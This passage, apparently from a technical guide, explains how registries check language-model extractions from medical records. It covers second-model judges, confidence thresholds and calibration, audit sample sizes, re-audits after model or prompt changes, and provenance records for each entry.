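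The team reread the 36 differences and judged that 8 were real errors, or 1.48 per cent of all values. Most of the others were small differences in dates or defensible readings of an unclear report. Neurologists who did the same task made 11 real errors, about 2 per cent. These numbers are too small to show that the vote is as good as a specialist. The team had also improved the prompt over nine rounds on the same 30 reports, so accuracy on new reports would probably be lower.

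A second model can instead be shown the first model's answer and asked to judge it. Mahbub and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as the judge, but only where Llama had found a diagnosis and the patient's record had no matching code. They chose a model from a different developer to reduce the risk of shared errors. On a random sample of these cases, the judge's chance-corrected agreement with a clinical psychologist was 0.80, where 1 is perfect. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 audits another system's decisions. The paper treats agreement between the two as a complement to checks by clinicians, not a replacement.

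### Confidence and review thresholds

A registry can also send a record to a person when the model's confidence seems low. The registry can measure this confidence in two ways, which may give very different numbers.

The first check is the label's probability. In the earlier example of scoring every label, "benign" scored 0.23, "malignant" 0.05 and "borderline" 0.02. Dividing each score by their sum gives "benign" a probability of 77 per cent. The developer should calculate this from the model's probabilities before masking, because masking can inflate the probability of a wrong label, as it did for "malignant" in another example above.

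The second is a confidence score that the model writes in a separate field. For example, a schema in Anthropic's guide to structured outputs has a category followed by a "confidence" field. The mask ensures that this field holds a number, but Anthropic's API can't restrict it to the range from 0 to 1. The model generates the number token by token like any other value, so it too can be valid but wrong. If a model writes 0.95 for nearly every record, no threshold will separate its correct answers from its wrong ones.

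Confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, about 90 per cent of the answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right. *Conformal Prediction and Verification of Large Language Model Extractions in EHR Data* calls language models "notoriously miscalibrated and overconfident". High accuracy doesn't show that a model's confidence is calibrated. *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs* (2026) presents a model that reads heart-scan reports with 99.65 per cent accuracy and estimates its own confidence, but the accuracy figure doesn't show whether its wrong answers had low confidence.

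*Confidence-linked and uncertainty-based staged framework for phenotype validation using large language models* (2025) provides better evidence for using uncertainty. Its three stages combine measures of uncertainty with selective human review. They cut manual review by 75 per cent, and F1 rose from 0.840 after the first stage to 0.955 after the third. The final score presumably includes the reviewers' corrections, so it measures the whole process rather than the model's calibration.

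To see how a threshold works, suppose that a registry has checked 1,000 records by hand and sorted them by label probability:

| Label probability | Records | Wrong | Reviews per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 30 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 70 | 14 | 5 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 200 | 12 | 17 |
| 0.99 or more | 700 | 7 | 100 |

Without review, the registry has 45 undetected errors. If people review every record below a threshold of 0.70, they check 30 records and leave 33 errors. With a threshold of 0.90, they check 100 and leave 19, and with 0.99, they check 300 and leave 7. Each increase in the threshold requires people to check more records for each additional error they find.

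If an undetected error is $k$ times as bad as a review, reviewing a record is worthwhile when its chance of being wrong exceeds $1/k$. At $k = 10$, the registry should review the first two groups, whose error rates are 40 and 20 per cent, but not the third, at 6 per cent. If the model's confidence were perfectly calibrated, the registry would review records with confidence below $1 - 1/k$, or 0.90. An overconfident model puts more of its errors in the top group, where catching them would require reviewing too many records.

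A registry with hand-checked records can measure the error rate in each group, as in the table, and use those rates to set the threshold. The confidence values then don't have to be accurate, only lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The registry has to measure the rates again if its documents change.

### Audits against the source

All of these checks miss errors that look consistent, well supported and confident. To estimate how many remain, someone has to compare a random sample of entries with the source documents.

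Suppose an auditor checks 300 random records and finds no errors in tumour behaviour. If the true error rate were $p$, the chance of finding none would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 5 per cent when $p$ is 0.99 per cent. The 95 per cent upper limit is therefore about 1 per cent, so a registry of 100,000 tumours could still have up to about 1,000 errors. If the auditor finds three errors, the upper limit rises to about 2.6 per cent. Both limits assume that the auditor notices every error in the sample.

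*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset that models extracted from hospital discharge summaries, uses a standard formula to decide how many records three doctors should check. For an expected accuracy $a$ and a margin of error $E$,

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{E^2}.$$

An expected accuracy of 80 per cent and a margin of 6 points require 171 cases for each section of the summaries. A registry that expects 99 per cent accuracy, with a margin of half a point, would need about 1,500. The dataset's team finished its software before the audit and didn't correct the entries the doctors reviewed. Its audit therefore avoids the main weakness of the multiple sclerosis study, which measured accuracy on the reports used to improve the prompt.

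The doctors saw the extracted values next to the source, which saves time but can make a reviewer too ready to accept the model's answer. An auditor can avoid this by recording a value from the source before looking at the model's answer.

**Rare labels** need their own samples. In the earlier example of a condition that affects 2 per cent of 10,000 patients, the registry listed 386 cases, 196 of them wrongly. A random sample of 300 from the whole registry would contain about 12 listed cases, about 6 of them wrong. The auditor would report an overall error rate of about 2 per cent and could overlook that about half the listed cases are false. Even if all 12 were right, the upper limit on the error rate for that label would be 22 per cent. A separate sample of 100 listed cases would contain about 51 false ones, which would make the problem clear.

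Missed cases are harder to find. The same registry wrongly recorded "no" for only 10 of 9,614 patients, so a random sample of 300 of those patients would probably include none of the 10. An auditor would do better to look where missed cases are likely, such as among patients who have a hospital code for the condition but a "no" in the registry. This finds errors but doesn't give an error rate, because the sample isn't random.

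### New audits after a change

An audit applies to one combination of model, prompt and schema. Murin ran the same prompts on GPT-5.4 nano and the larger GPT-5.4 in the study of discharge summaries described above. Switching models changed the entry for the main reason for admission on 45.7 to 47.8 per cent of 1,500 notes, depending on the prompt. Rewording the prompt changed it on about one note in eight with the larger model and roughly three in ten with the smaller one. Both models ran at a temperature of zero, so random sampling doesn't explain the differences. Some notes may have two defensible answers, but an audit of the smaller model's entries would still be a poor guide to the larger one's.

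A new schema can change which entries get a label, even when it keeps that label. If a registry adds "borderline" to "benign" and "malignant", some tumours will move out of both old groups, so the old error rates for those two labels will no longer apply.

To save work, a registry can keep the audited documents and run the new version on them. Someone then needs to check only the entries that changed, because the audit already established the right answers for the rest. The registry should add new documents from time to time, or developers may end up fitting the prompt to the old ones.

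Gupta, Mbatuegwu and colleagues (2027) describe a stricter procedure in *A Deployed Framework for Structured Clinical Extraction from Multi-Turn Health Conversations*. Their system turns health chatbot conversations into records for four HIV programmes in South Africa and Zimbabwe, which have served more than 170,000 people. The team first compares models on 398 conversations labelled by counsellors and clinicians. Before each release, it runs 134 test scenarios several times on the complete system, with the same model, prompts and settings that patients will encounter.

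Total scores did not show serious differences between the models. Two models had almost the same total score on the 398 conversations, but checking the most important fields separately revealed omissions of HIV status. When the team repeated the test with later settings, the models' ranking on those fields changed, and the total score again did not show this change. In the scenarios, the system's backup model, which comes from another provider, asserted an HIV status without support 20 times, compared with once for the main model. A registry that switches to the backup during an outage could therefore collect many more false entries until the main model returns.

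Gupta and colleagues recommend using ordinary code to check anything that can be stated as a fact about the record, such as "HIV status must be empty". They use a language model to judge only behaviour that depends on the conversation. When they audited this judge by comparing its verdicts with direct checks of the records, they found faults in the judge, the evidence it received and the tests. Correcting these faults didn't change which of the tested models did better.

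### What to keep with each entry

*Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on medical records, proposes a process that combines most of these checks. Code first tests every record for validity, missing fields, impossible ranges and contradictions. A person reviews the record if it fails a test, if the model has low confidence or abstains, or if the document is an unfamiliar kind. The reviewer sees the supporting passage highlighted, and the software stores each correction with a link to that passage. A new version of the system goes into full use only after tests on a fixed set of documents and a limited trial, and the registry must be able to return to the old version. The review offers this process as an example and doesn't test it. It compares eight published systems in detail and places only two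 in its highest category of evidence.

The process depends on *provenance*, a record of where each value came from. For the fibroadenoma that a model had labelled "malignant", the registry might keep this:

```json
{
  "field": "tumour_behaviour",
  "value": "benign",
  "model_value": "malignant",
  "source": {
    "document": "report-1042",
    "start": 412,
    "end": 441,
    "text": "Sections show a fibroadenoma."
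  },
  "model": "example-model-2026-11-03",
  "prompt_version": "12",
  "schema_version": "3",
  "failed_checks": ["second model disagreed"],
  "reviewer": "R07",
  "reviewed_on": "2026-12-01"
}
```

The registry's software should fill in the model and version numbers, because a language model could write a valid but wrong version number as easily as a wrong diagnosis. If the registry keeps the model's original value next to the correction, it can count how often reviewers correct each label. The reviewer's code identifies who can explain a decision and lets the registry check whether one reviewer accepts far more of the model's answers than the others do. If an audit later finds that schema version 3 led the model to mislabel phyllodes tumours, the registry can find every entry made under that version and check those first.
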